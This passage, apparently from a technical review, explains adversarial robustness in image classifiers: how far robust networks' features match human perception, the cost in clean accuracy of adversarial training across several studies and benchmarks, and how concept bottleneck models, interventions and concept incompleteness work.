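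To examine the features inside a network, Engstrom and colleagues altered one photograph until the numbers in the last layer before the output matched those for a second photograph, much as Ilyas and colleagues did to rebuild training images. The altered photograph still looked like the original when the network was ordinary, but came to resemble the second photograph when the network was robust. This worked even for kinds of object missing from the training data and for structured random patterns.

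They also altered images to make a single number in the list as large as possible. In robust networks, this produced recognisable parts of objects, and increasing the same number produced the same concept from different starting images. The test photographs for which that number was largest also showed that concept. In ordinary networks, the results mostly looked meaningless. This is some of the best evidence that people could name robust features, but the researchers judged the pictures by eye.

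### Can people recognise what the network recognises?

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) gave participants a similar test in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They started from random noise and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same activity in a network as a natural photograph did. The network classifies the result, which they call a model metamer, the same way as the photograph. Participants had to choose which of 16 categories each metamer belonged to.

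People did little better than chance at recognising metamers that matched the activity in the late layers of ordinary networks, and many of these images looked like noise. Metamers from adversarially trained networks were much easier to recognise. Training on random changes of the same size did not have this effect, so the search for the worst-case change matters. Adversarial training brought a similar improvement in networks that recognise spoken words. But people still recognised late-layer metamers from adversarially trained networks less well than natural images.

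Adversarial training directly penalises a network only for responding to small changes that people do not notice. A network can also differ from people by ignoring things they can see, and metamers test for this. If an image looks like noise to us but the network responds to it as it would to a picture of a dog, the network has ignored everything that distinguishes the two images. Feather and colleagues point out that adversarial training was not guaranteed to help with this, and it helped only in part.

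Among 25 adversarially trained vision networks, robustness correlated only weakly with how well people recognised the metamers, and the correlation (0.31) was not statistically significant. Two networks were also built to be about equally robust without adversarial training, and people recognised one's metamers much better than the other's. Other networks tended to fail on the same metamers as people did, which suggests that each network has invariances of its own.

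### Small changes that alter what people see

If robust networks rely on the features that people use, a change that fools the networks should also fool people. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested this with photographs of nine kinds of animal. They used PGD to alter each photograph, then showed it to online participants for a fifth of a second and asked which animal it was.

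The changes to each image could be up to 30 in ℓ2 distance. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, and the greatest possible distance is 388. Random changes of size 30 do not affect what people see, and changes designed to fool an ordinary network had almost no effect either. But when the changes were designed on a robust network, trained with an ℓ2 limit of 3, people failed to name the original animal about 90% of the time.

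The researchers could also choose what people would see instead. When they altered pictures to make people see a particular animal, participants named that animal 60% of the time, against about 11% by chance. Blending in part of a real photograph of the animal, within the same limit, had no such effect. The method also worked on unrelated pictures from the internet, where participants named the intended animal 55% of the time. People must therefore respond to some of the same features as the robust network, even when images are changed by ten times the distance used in training.

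The strength and type of the prior mattered. Networks trained with an ℓ2 limit of 3 had more effect on people than those trained with a limit of 1, but raising the limit to 10 made the changes less efficient. Networks trained with an ℓ∞ limit steered people's answers much less well than those trained with an ℓ2 limit.

Even the best match was incomplete, since people typically needed a change about twice as large as a robust network did to be equally disrupted. The experiment also tests only the features that PGD altered. A robust network could have other features that mean nothing to people, and the attack would not reveal them if changing visible features was enough for it to succeed.

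### Signs of a remaining gap

*Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2023) compared the scale of detail that people and networks depend on. Spatial frequency measures how finely a pattern alternates between light and dark. The researchers added noise to photographs in one frequency band at a time and measured how much noise reduced accuracy to 50%. If a little noise in a band was enough, the person or network depended on that band.

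Fourteen people depended on a band one octave wide, meaning that its highest frequency was twice its lowest. The bands of 76 networks were between 2.3 and 6 octaves wide, so noise that was too coarse or too fine to bother people still disrupted the networks. Adversarial training made this worse. One architecture's band widened as the researchers increased ε, and an adversarially trained network had the widest band.

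Some of this widening may be due to the networks' accuracy on clean images, which fell with stronger adversarial training. A network that starts closer to 50% accuracy needs less noise in any band to fall to that level. Subramanian and colleagues also cite research that found robust networks rely mainly on low frequencies, so a network may be sensitive to noise in a band without getting most of its information from that band. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that robust training simply makes a network see as people do.

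Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied everything that a network accepts as an example of a class. They started with random noise and altered it until the network was more than 90% confident that it showed, say, a cat. They repeated this many times and measured the images' effective dimension, which is the number of independent ways they varied.

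CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 pixel values. The images that an ordinary network accepted had an effective dimension of about 3,060, while real photographs of one class had an effective dimension of about 10. Across 18 networks, the effective dimension of the accepted images tended to be lower when the network was more robust, but it still averaged about 250 for the most robust networks. Most of the images these networks accepted still looked like noise, though some were recognisable for a few classes, such as deer, horse and dog.

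The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. People would also accept drawings and badly degraded photographs of cats, which CIFAR-10 doesn't include, so the figure for human vision should be higher than 10. The 90% threshold is also unusually high for robust networks, which are typically only 60–70% confident about photographs they classify correctly. But a network that is more confident about noise than about a real photograph has clearly kept some features people cannot recognise.

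These images seem to conflict with the recognisable ones that Engstrom and colleagues produced from noise, perhaps because the methods differed. Salvatore and colleagues stopped as soon as the network was confident enough, which favours the smallest change that turns noise into a "cat" for the network. Engstrom and colleagues instead matched a whole list of features or maximised a single one. A network may therefore have many recognisable features and still base its answer on a few unrecognisable ones.

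### Images built to split robust classifiers

The most demanding comparison with people is by Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They took four robust ImageNet classifiers with different architectures, all trained with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, and searched for images that two of them would confidently classify differently, for example one as a lion and the other as a race car.

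Reznik and colleagues searched over the inputs to BigGAN, a network that generates photograph-like pictures, because similar searches over raw pixels had often produced unrecognisable images. An evolutionary algorithm generated a batch of inputs, scored each resulting picture by how strongly the two classifiers favoured their assigned classes, and moved its search towards the inputs that scored best. This produced three pictures for each combination of six classifier pairs and 56 ordered class pairs, or 1,008 images in total.

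Sixty participants then chose between the two classes, and ten of them judged each image. The table shows how often each predictor matched an individual participant's choice. Random guessing would match 50% of the time.

| Predictor | Images | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four classifiers | Built to split it from another classifier | 48.6–51.3% |
| Majority of the other participants | The same images | 85.0–86.8% |
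| Each of the four classifiers | Built to split two of the others | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 further robust classifiers (average) | All 1,008 | 67.3% |
| Another participant (average) | All 1,008 | 81.3% |

Even when all ten participants gave the same answer, the targeted classifiers agreed with them only 45.3–54.5% of the time, so the classifiers' low scores did not come from pictures that confused people.

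But the experiment's design partly explains this result. The two classifiers used to build an image always give opposite answers, so exactly one of them matches any participant's choice. Each of the four classifiers was compared equally often, so their average agreement with participants had to be 50%, no matter how closely they resembled people. An individual classifier could still have scored well above 50%. In simulations by Reznik and colleagues, a classifier that drew its boundaries where people do agreed with participants 85.5–87.9% of the time. The even split therefore shows that none of the four was much closer to people than the others.

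The test is harsh because the search looks for mistakes. Even if two classifiers agreed with people about 99 pictures in 100, an algorithm that can generate endless pictures would find the exceptions, and on each of them at least one classifier would contradict most people. The result shows that a search can find confident disagreements among fairly natural-looking images, but not how common they are.

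The 17 further classifiers give a fairer comparison, because the researchers built and selected the images without using these classifiers or targeting the participants. Participants agreed with one another 14 percentage points more often than the classifiers agreed with participants. The classifiers agreed with one another on only 67.2% of the images, about as often as they agreed with participants. More robust classifiers did not agree with participants more often. However, all of the images came from regions where some robust classifiers disagree, and these regions are probably unusually difficult for other robust classifiers.

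These percentages don't apply to ordinary photographs, for which the four targeted classifiers picked the right label from 1,000 possibilities 71.0–79.7% of the time. The experiment also had no ordinary classifiers for comparison, so we can't tell from it whether adversarial training had brought the robust ones closer to people. An earlier study that Reznik and colleagues describe suggests that it does. When researchers designed small images that an ordinary network and a robust one would classify differently, people tended to agree with the robust one.

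This is compatible with Gaziv and colleagues' finding that robust networks and people often agree on which changes make a picture look more like a dog. Two observers can agree on that and still disagree about how many dog-like features it takes to outweigh the cat-like ones. Adversarial training does little to determine how a network weighs those features against each other. Changing every pixel value by 4/255 moves an image a distance of only about 6, while typical photographs are 130 apart, so the training doesn't cover most of the space between a lion and a race car. The networks that steered people best were also trained with an ℓ2 limit, whereas all of the classifiers in the newer experiment were trained with an ℓ∞ limit.

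A classifier can also disagree with people about a category without relying on features that they cannot see. It could use only features that anyone can name, such as manes and wheels, but weigh them differently than we do. The noise images that Salvatore and colleagues found are more direct evidence that illegible features survive, because they contain nothing like a mane or a wheel that people could recognize.

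## How much accuracy does adversarial training cost?

Ordinary training uses any feature that predicts the label, so discouraging some of those features may make a model less accurate. In Ilyas and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered test images) by more than four percentage points but raised robust accuracy, which is accuracy when an attacker may change each image within a set limit.

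Researchers disagree about whether this loss of accuracy is unavoidable or results from current training methods. If it is unavoidable, non-robust features contain information that robust features lack, and a model that doesn't use non-robust features must make more mistakes. Otherwise, better training could recover the lost accuracy using robust features alone.

### A task where the loss is unavoidable

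Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has two kinds of feature:

- One strong feature equals the label with probability p, and is the opposite of the label otherwise.
- Each of d weak features is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1.

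Let p = 0.95, d = 100 and η = 0.3. A single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 61.8% of the time. Averaging all 100 cancels most of the noise, as with the noisy pixels in the earlier example. The average has a standard deviation of 0.1, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time. The strong feature alone is right 95% of the time.

Now suppose an adversary can shift every feature by up to 2η, or 0.6. This can move the average of the weak features from 0.3y to −0.3y. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.6 cannot change its sign.

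| Classifier uses | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| Strong feature | 95% | 95% |

Adversarial training makes a linear classifier learn the second rule, because the adversary can reverse the weak features' signal but not the strong one's. This lowers clean accuracy by 4.87 percentage points.

A more complicated rule could combine both kinds of feature, but Tsipras and colleagues proved a limit for every possible classifier. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy against this adversary is at most δp/(1 − p). With p = 0.95, the limit is 19δ:

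| Clean accuracy is at least | Robust accuracy is at most |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 99.9% | 1.9% |

The proof works because a shift of 2η makes the weak features of one class look exactly like those of the other. If an input has label +1 and a correct strong feature, then after the attack its strong feature still points to +1 but its weak features point to −1. An unaltered input with label −1 and an incorrect strong feature looks the same, so any classifier that gets one of them right will get the other wrong.

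Let u be the classifier's error rate on unaltered inputs whose strong feature is correct, and v its error rate on those whose strong feature is incorrect. Its clean error is pu + (1 − p)v. The attack makes each kind of input look like the other kind from the opposite class, so the classifier's accuracy under attack is pv + (1 − p)u. When p is at least ½, this accuracy is at most p/(1 − p) times the clean error.

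A classifier can exceed 95% accuracy only by following the weak features when they contradict the strong one. In unaltered data, the strong feature is wrong for one input in 20, and following the weak features corrects most of those errors. But the adversary can create the same contradiction in the other 19 inputs, where following the weak features gives the wrong answer. More training data would not remove this limit, which applies even to a classifier built with exact knowledge of the distribution.

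Tsipras and colleagues also measured the loss of accuracy on real photographs. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 92.20%. Adversarial training lowered this to 89.64% when each pixel value could change by up to 2/255, 86.54% at 4/255 and 79.57% at 8/255. At 8/255, leaving half of the training images unaltered raised clean accuracy to 84.72% but reduced robust accuracy from 41.93% to 37.56%.

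### Are real classes too close together?

The theorem assumes that an adversary can make inputs from one class indistinguishable from inputs from the other. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues questioned whether this is true of real images in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020). They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference between corresponding pixel values. If images from different classes are always more than 2ε apart, changing the pixels in both by up to ε cannot make them identical.

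The closest CIFAR-10 training images from different classes were 0.212 apart, on a scale from 0 to 1. With an attack limit ε of 8/255, or about 0.031, this distance is more than three times 2ε. Yang and colleagues found similar separation for handwritten digits, house numbers and Restricted ImageNet, apart from a few duplicated or very noisy images.

They then proved that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists whenever the classes are this far apart. It compares each input with every image that could belong to each class and picks the class of the nearest one. An image that has moved by ε is still within ε of its own class and more than ε from every other class, so the classifier gives the same answer. Yang and colleagues conclude that the tradeoff is not intrinsic to image classification.

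The proof is sound, but it requires every possible image to be well separated from those in other classes, and they could only measure the images in a dataset. In a space with many dimensions, separation within a sample is weak evidence that all possible images are separated. The task that Tsipras and colleagues constructed would pass the same test, although no classifier for it is both accurate and robust. With the numbers above, two inputs from opposite classes are within 2ε = 1.2 of each other only if all 100 weak features differ by less than 1.2. Each does so with a probability of about 56%, so the chance that all of them do is about 1 in 10²⁵, and a sample of 50,000 inputs would almost certainly look well separated.

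Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not guarantee perfect accuracy on the whole distribution, but they expect close pairs to be too rare to matter much. In the constructed task, however, the tradeoff is severe even though close pairs are extremely rare.

Human vision provides better evidence. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, point out that if people cannot notice the permitted changes, people are themselves an accurate and robust classifier. Robust features are therefore enough for human-level accuracy. However, models are more accurate than people on some benchmarks, and Tsipras and colleagues suggest that this may be because the models use fragile features that people ignore. Removing those features could then reduce accuracy even if a model used the remaining ones as well as a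 person does.

### How much of the loss comes from limited data?

Tsipras and colleagues explain the loss of accuracy by assuming that no classifier is both accurate and robust. Raghunathan and colleagues showed that adversarial training can reduce accuracy even when the learner can represent a perfect, robust rule.

A simplified version of their example has two input numbers, a and b, and the correct output is always a. The learner predicts a weighted sum of the two, using the smallest weights that fit its data. Before it has any examples that involve a or b, both weights are zero. After we add a correctly labelled example in which a = b = 1 and the output is 1, both weights become ½. The weight on a has improved, but the learner now uses b as well. If b is usually larger than a, with an average square of 10 compared with 1, the average squared error rises from 1 to 2.75.

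Adversarial training also adds correctly labelled examples. When the training set is too small to determine the right rule, fitting these examples can worsen predictions on other inputs. This problem should disappear with more data, and Raghunathan and colleagues found that the loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 shrank as they enlarged the training set.

Tsipras and colleagues had reported an apparently opposite pattern, in which adversarial training sometimes improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on handwritten digits, and reduced it only as they added more. Both patterns could be parts of the same curve. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis in which the accuracy loss first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks to zero, if the adversary is weak. If the adversary can change an input enough to alter its correct label, some loss remains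 even with unlimited data.

Raghunathan and colleagues used robust self-training to reduce the loss of accuracy. They trained an ordinary network on the labelled images, used it to label 500,000 more images, and then trained a second network adversarially on both sets. They proved that this procedure never increases the error on unaltered inputs in linear regression without noise, assuming unlimited unlabelled data. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 with alterations limited to 8/255.

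| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary, with extra images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial, with extra images | 91.8% | 58.5% |

The extra images reduced the loss from 7.9 points to 4.6, so limited data explains a good part of the loss. This experiment doesn't show whether still more images would remove the rest.

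Yang and colleagues found other signs that robust networks have trouble generalising. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.84% of its training images correctly but only 83.51% of the test images. An ordinary network scored 100% and 93.81%. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, raised the robust network's test accuracy to 85.20% and left its robust accuracy almost unchanged.

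Adversarial training may lose some accuracy without gaining any robustness. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied training images that a network classified correctly but could misclassify after a change of less than 0.8/255. When they weakened the training attack on these images alone, clean accuracy improved and robustness barely changed. Weakening the attack on the other images made the network much less robust.

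### Choosing a balance

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduced TRADES, a training method that lets developers choose how to balance clean accuracy against robustness. The paper illustrates the tradeoff with inputs that are points on a line, divided into stretches of length ε that alternate between two classes. A point's position determines its class exactly, so a classifier can achieve perfect clean accuracy. But that classifier's robust accuracy is zero, because an adversary who can move any point by ε can always push it into the other class. A classifier that ignores the input and always gives the same answer scores 50% on both measures. In the task that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, the input does not determine the label exactly, but this example shows that a tradeoff can arise even when it does.

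TRADES separates a classifier's robust error into two parts:

robust error = clean error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but would get wrong after a permitted change. In the task with one strong and 100 weak features, averaging the weak features gives a clean error of 0.13% and a boundary error of 99.73%. Using the strong feature gives a clean error of 5% and no boundary error.

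During training, TRADES minimises the average of

L(f(x), y) + β · max over δ in S of L(f(x), f(x + δ)),

where f(x) is the network's output for image x, L measures how far apart its two arguments are, and S is the set of permitted changes. The first term penalises wrong answers on unaltered images. The second penalises the network if its output changes when the image does, whether or not the original answer was right. The number β controls the balance between them. Zhang and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with different values of β and a limit of about 8/255:

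| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As β rises, each added point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raised robust accuracy by 18.2, while raising it from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by another 5.3 points and raised robust accuracy by only 6.0. On handwritten digits, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by just 0.25 points.

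A low β can recover accuracy, but it also weakens the penalty on outputs that small changes to the input can alter. The network can then keep using more of its non-robust features, which works against the goal of removing features that people cannot see.

### The loss across 186 models

Papers on robust models usually report clean and robust accuracy without giving an ordinary network's results for comparison. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adds this comparison for 186 models, dating from 2018 to 2024, from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers. Robust accuracy here is accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks.

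The table shows the average results for each benchmark. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The last two columns give the average loss of clean accuracy in percentage points. The first of these compares each adversarially trained network with an ordinary network of the same or a similar architecture, and the second includes only pairs whose architectures match exactly.

| Benchmark and limit | Models | Clean | Robust | Loss, same or similar | Loss, exact matches |
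|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.5 | 14.0 |

The average loss ranges from 3.5 to 17.5 points, but the upper figure is probably too high. Bunzel used a similar network's accuracy when no published result for an architecture could be found. The most robust CIFAR-100 model has a clean accuracy of 75.13% and a reported loss of 20.21 points, which implies that the substitute network scored 95.34%. That is the substitute's accuracy on CIFAR-10. A comparable ordinary network scores only 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which is harder. The 14.0-point loss from exact matches is more trustworthy, although it is based on only ten models.

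Other choices make the loss look smaller than it is. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models under the ℓ∞ limit used extra training data, which would probably have helped the ordinary networks too. For ImageNet, Bunzel used the accuracy that ordinary networks reached with their original training recipes instead of later, improved ones.

The average loss is much larger when robust models are compared with the best ordinary models of any architecture. It is 12.0 points on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ limit and 17.9 points on ImageNet. These figures are closer to what a developer would give up by choosing a typical robust model over the best available one, but they also include the effects of differences in architecture and data.

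The average clean accuracy of robust models on ImageNet rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024. The best ordinary model improved from 87.54% to 91.00% over the same period, so the gap between the two narrowed from about 25 percentage points to 14.

The robust CIFAR-10 model with the smallest loss of accuracy under the ℓ∞ limit was only 4.27 points below the best ordinary model. It combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one. This may defend well against attacks, but it doesn't remove illegible features, because the ordinary classifier can still use them.

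### What would it take to reach human robustness?

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in VanillaBench has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. It uses MeanSparse, a method that modifies a network after adversarial training. The 75.28% may be too high, because on CIFAR-100, according to RobustBench, a stronger attack reduced the robust accuracy of a MeanSparse model from 44.78% to 42.25%, slightly below that of the network MeanSparse had modified. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, from 2026, ranks a different network, from 2024, first on CIFAR-10.

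The top-ranked network in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). It has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy, the latter about three points above the previous record. The researchers trained it on 500 million samples, most of them synthetic images from generative models.

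To choose its size and the amount of data, they first derived scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's loss from the resources used to train it. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million adjustable weights on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. For images of a given quality, one of their formulas is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. (This β is unrelated to the one in TRADES.) The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, but E remains however large they become.

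According to this formula, robust accuracy levels off at about 90%, even with unlimited images as good as the real ones. Reaching that level through computing power alone would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. The forecast assumes the training methods and family of networks used in that study, so it is more a reason to develop better methods than a prediction of when networks will become robust.

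Bartoldson and colleagues then tested whether people would do better than the record network on the attacked images. Three members of the research team classified the 2,629 attacked images that the network had misclassified. If we assume that people would have recognised all the others, their average accuracy across all the attacked images was 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. They were about 25 percentage points more accurate on the unaltered versions of the 2,629 images, so the attack had caused much of the difficulty. The sample was very small, but Gaziv and colleagues also found that attacks designed on robust networks can change what people see.

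The researchers used GPT-4's answers to help judge that 727 of the attacked images no longer clearly showed the labelled object. For 39% of these, the network chose the same wrong class as most of the people. Excluding the 727 images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the estimate for humans to 96.46%.

These images weaken the argument that people are perfectly robust classifiers, at least for small pictures and a limit of 8/255. They also show why the distances that Yang and colleagues measured can mislead. A picture of a horse may be far from every picture of a dog in the dataset and still be within 8/255 of an image that people would call a dog.

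Bartoldson and colleagues found early signs that attacks also produce such images during training. The network then learns to call an image that looks like a dog "horse", and so to ignore a feature that people use. A smaller limit on the changes to each image would produce fewer of these mistakes, but the network could then keep any illegible feature that only larger changes can flip.

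## How does a concept bottleneck work, and what does it cost?

With a concept bottleneck, people list the permitted features before training, whereas after adversarial training, developers still have to find out which features the model uses. How much accuracy the model loses depends on whether the listed features contain the information needed for the task, and on how well a network can recognise them.

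Koh and colleagues built their bottleneck from an ordinary image network. They gave one layer a unit for each of the k concepts and penalised the network when those units' outputs differed from human-supplied concept labels. In their formula f(g(x)), the concept predictor g is the network up to and including that layer, and f, which computes the answer, is the rest.

### Three ways to train the model

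Each training example consists of an image x, its true concept values c and the correct answer y. The loss L_C measures the error in the concepts, added up over all k of them, and the loss L_Y measures the error in the answer. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of minimising these losses over the training set:

- Independent training fits the two parts separately. g minimises the sum of L_C(g(x), c), and f minimises the sum of L_Y(f(c), y). This means that f learns from true concept values, although in use it will receive predicted ones.
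- Sequential training fits g in the same way, then fits f to g's predictions by minimising the sum of L_Y(f(g(x)), y). f can then learn to rely less on concepts that g often gets wrong.
- Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising the sum of L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ·L_C(g(x), c). g can now adjust its concept values to improve the answer, and the number λ sets how heavily training penalises concept errors.

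As λ approaches zero, joint training turns into ordinary training, which ignores the concept labels. As λ grows very large, it approaches sequential training.

### Following one x-ray through the model

Suppose g gives a knee x-ray a value of 2 for bone spurs and 1 for narrowing of the joint space. (The real list has ten entries.) If f computes the severity of arthritis, on a scale from 0 to 3, as 0.6 × spurs + 0.7 × narrowing, the predicted severity is 1.9.

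A radiologist sees from the x-ray that the supposed spur is an artefact of the image. The radiologist changes the first value from 2 to 0, f runs again, and the grade drops to 0.7. Changing a concept value in this way is called an intervention. In the actual x-ray model, f was a small neural network, but the procedure was the same. An intervention shows how the model's answer depends on a concept value, but not whether bone spurs cause arthritis.

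An ordinary network has no obvious place to make such a correction. When Koh and colleagues used a linear classifier to read each concept from the internal activity of ordinary networks, they got 9.3% of the bird attributes wrong, compared with 3.4% for a sequential bottleneck. Even if a combination of units predicted bone spurs well, a radiologist would still not know from it how to change only the model's treatment of bone spurs.

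### Accuracy on knees and birds

The x-ray data contain 36,369 observations of knees. The bird data, known as CUB, contain 11,788 photographs of 200 species. The table gives the share of birds that each model misidentified and the root mean square error (RMSE) of its x-ray grades, which is roughly the typical distance between the predicted and true grade.

| Model | Bird error | X-ray RMSE |
|---|---|---|
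| Standard | 17.5% | 0.441 |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 0.435 |

The bottleneck lowered bird identification accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. On x-rays, bottlenecks trained jointly or sequentially did slightly better than the standard model, by more than the variation between training runs. The independent bottleneck's results varied too much to tell whether it differed from the standard model.

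However, the bottleneck models learned from concept labels, which the standard model did not have. Koh and colleagues also trained a network that had to predict the concepts as a side task but did not have to use them in its answer. Its error was 16.2% on birds, the lowest of all, and 0.425 on x-rays. Compared with this network, the joint bottleneck's error was 3.7 points higher on birds and only 0.007 lower on x-rays, a difference within the variation between runs. Most of the gain on x-rays therefore seems to come from the extra labels, and the restriction itself probably made little difference there.

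### Why the restriction was cheap for x-rays

Radiologists use the ten x-ray concepts to grade arthritis, so the list contains most of what determines the grade. The researchers probably strengthened the link between the concepts and the grade when they filled gaps in the data. Nobody had recorded most of the concepts for patients who had never reached the usual threshold for arthritis in either knee, so the researchers entered zeros. A bone spur in the data therefore indicates that the patient reached the threshold at some point.

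The concepts made learning more efficient too. With about a quarter of the x-rays, the sequential bottleneck did as well as the standard model did with all of them. Koh and colleagues offer a partial explanation from linear regression, where for large training sets

(excess error of an independent bottleneck) / (excess error of a standard model) ≤ ((k/d)·σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²).

Excess error is the error that better training could remove, d is the number of input values, and σ_C² and σ_Y² are the amounts of noise in the concepts and the answer. If there are 100 times as many inputs as concepts and the concepts have a tenth of the answer's noise, the ratio is at most 0.1. If the concepts are instead as noisy as the answer, the limit rises to about 0.5.

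This derivation explains how a short list of reliable concepts can save data, but it fits the x-ray data imperfectly. A single radiologist recorded most of the concepts, whereas two assigned each grade and a third settled some of their disagreements, so the concept labels were not obviously less noisy than the grades. The derivation also assumes that the answer depends on the input only through the concepts, so it doesn't apply when the list leaves out something that affects the answer.

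In the bird dataset, Koh and colleagues replaced the labels of individual photographs with a majority vote for each species. If most photographs of crows had the label "black wings", every crow photograph got it. Each species then has its own combination of the 112 attributes, so a fully correct list would identify the species. But g gets about 3.4% of attributes wrong, nearly four per photograph, which can be enough to confuse similar species. Joint training reduced the effect of these errors by letting g adapt its concept values to the task. This also allows leakage, where a concept value carries information beyond the concept it names.

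### What corrections are worth

Koh and colleagues simulated a radiologist's help by replacing predicted x-ray concepts with the recorded ones. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the RMSE from above 0.4 to about 0.3, a far larger improvement than any training scheme had produced.

How well correcting concepts works depends on how the model was trained. With all ten concepts corrected, the independent bottleneck was the most accurate, because its f had learned from true concept values. Without corrections, it was slightly less accurate than the others. When the researchers trained a joint model with a very low λ, correcting its concepts slightly increased its error, because its concept values no longer matched the concepts they were named after.

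Corrections also reduced errors on birds, but a large reduction required several corrections. Koh and colleagues corrected related attributes together, such as all the wing colours, and only for visible parts of the bird. In the sequential and joint models, f receives raw scores instead of yes or no, so the researchers used the 95th percentile of the training scores for "yes" and the 5th for "no". Corrections were more effective in a joint model that gave f probabilities instead of raw scores, but that model's error without corrections was 22.4%.

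Koh and colleagues acknowledge that these bird results are optimistic. The corrected values came from the species' majority vote, so each correction gave f part of a code that identifies the species. A person looking at the photograph would often enter a different value. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found that the original labels for individual photographs agree with the species labels only about 82% of the time, and about 84% when the annotator was certain.

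A correction can also fail if the score for "curved beak" responds to the bird's overall appearance, because f will have learned to treat that score as evidence about the species. Someone who inspects the beak and corrects the score then gives f a value with a different meaning from the one f learned. Saralajew and colleagues raise this problem but do not test interventions directly.

### When the list leaves something out

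Concept incompleteness means that the named concepts do not hold all the information needed to predict the answer. A list of concepts C is complete for an answer Y and an input X if

I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0.

This means that once we know the true concept values, we learn almost nothing more about the answer by looking at the input. The quantity I is the conditional mutual information, H(Y | C) − H(Y | X, C), where H is the remaining uncertainty about the answer, in bits.

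For example, suppose two equally common species share every listed attribute and differ only in a spot behind the eye. The concepts leave one bit of uncertainty about which of the two a photograph shows, and the photograph itself removes it, so I is one bit. A classifier that receives only the true concepts will identify these birds correctly half the time, no matter how much data it has, while an ordinary network could learn to detect the spot.

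A strict bottleneck loses accuracy whenever the missing information would have changed the best answer, but not when it would only have made the model more confident in the same answer. In the coin game, a designer who listed "wall reached" but forgot "coin touched" would have made the intended objective impossible to learn.

Saralajew and colleagues measured incompleteness on the birds by training classifiers using only the attributes that the original annotator had recorded for each photograph. The best classifier identified 37.5% of the birds, while a joint bottleneck that learned from the species labels identified 72.6%.

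The 37.5% figure is not a strict ceiling, because one crowdworker labelled each photograph and sometimes made mistakes, and a yes/no label cannot record that a wing is reddish brown. Even allowing for this, the attributes people recorded seem to hold much less information than the models use.

*Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) treats the 112 bird attributes as a complete description of the task, while Saralajew and colleagues call the dataset incomplete. Each is right about a different set of labels. The attribute labels assigned to each species are complete, because every species has its own combination. But they mark a bird's legs as grey even when a branch hides them, and a model can get that label right only by working out the species, or something close to it, from other parts of the picture. The labels for individual photographs are incomplete,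 and they are the ones that matter if the aim is to restrict a model to what people can see in the image.

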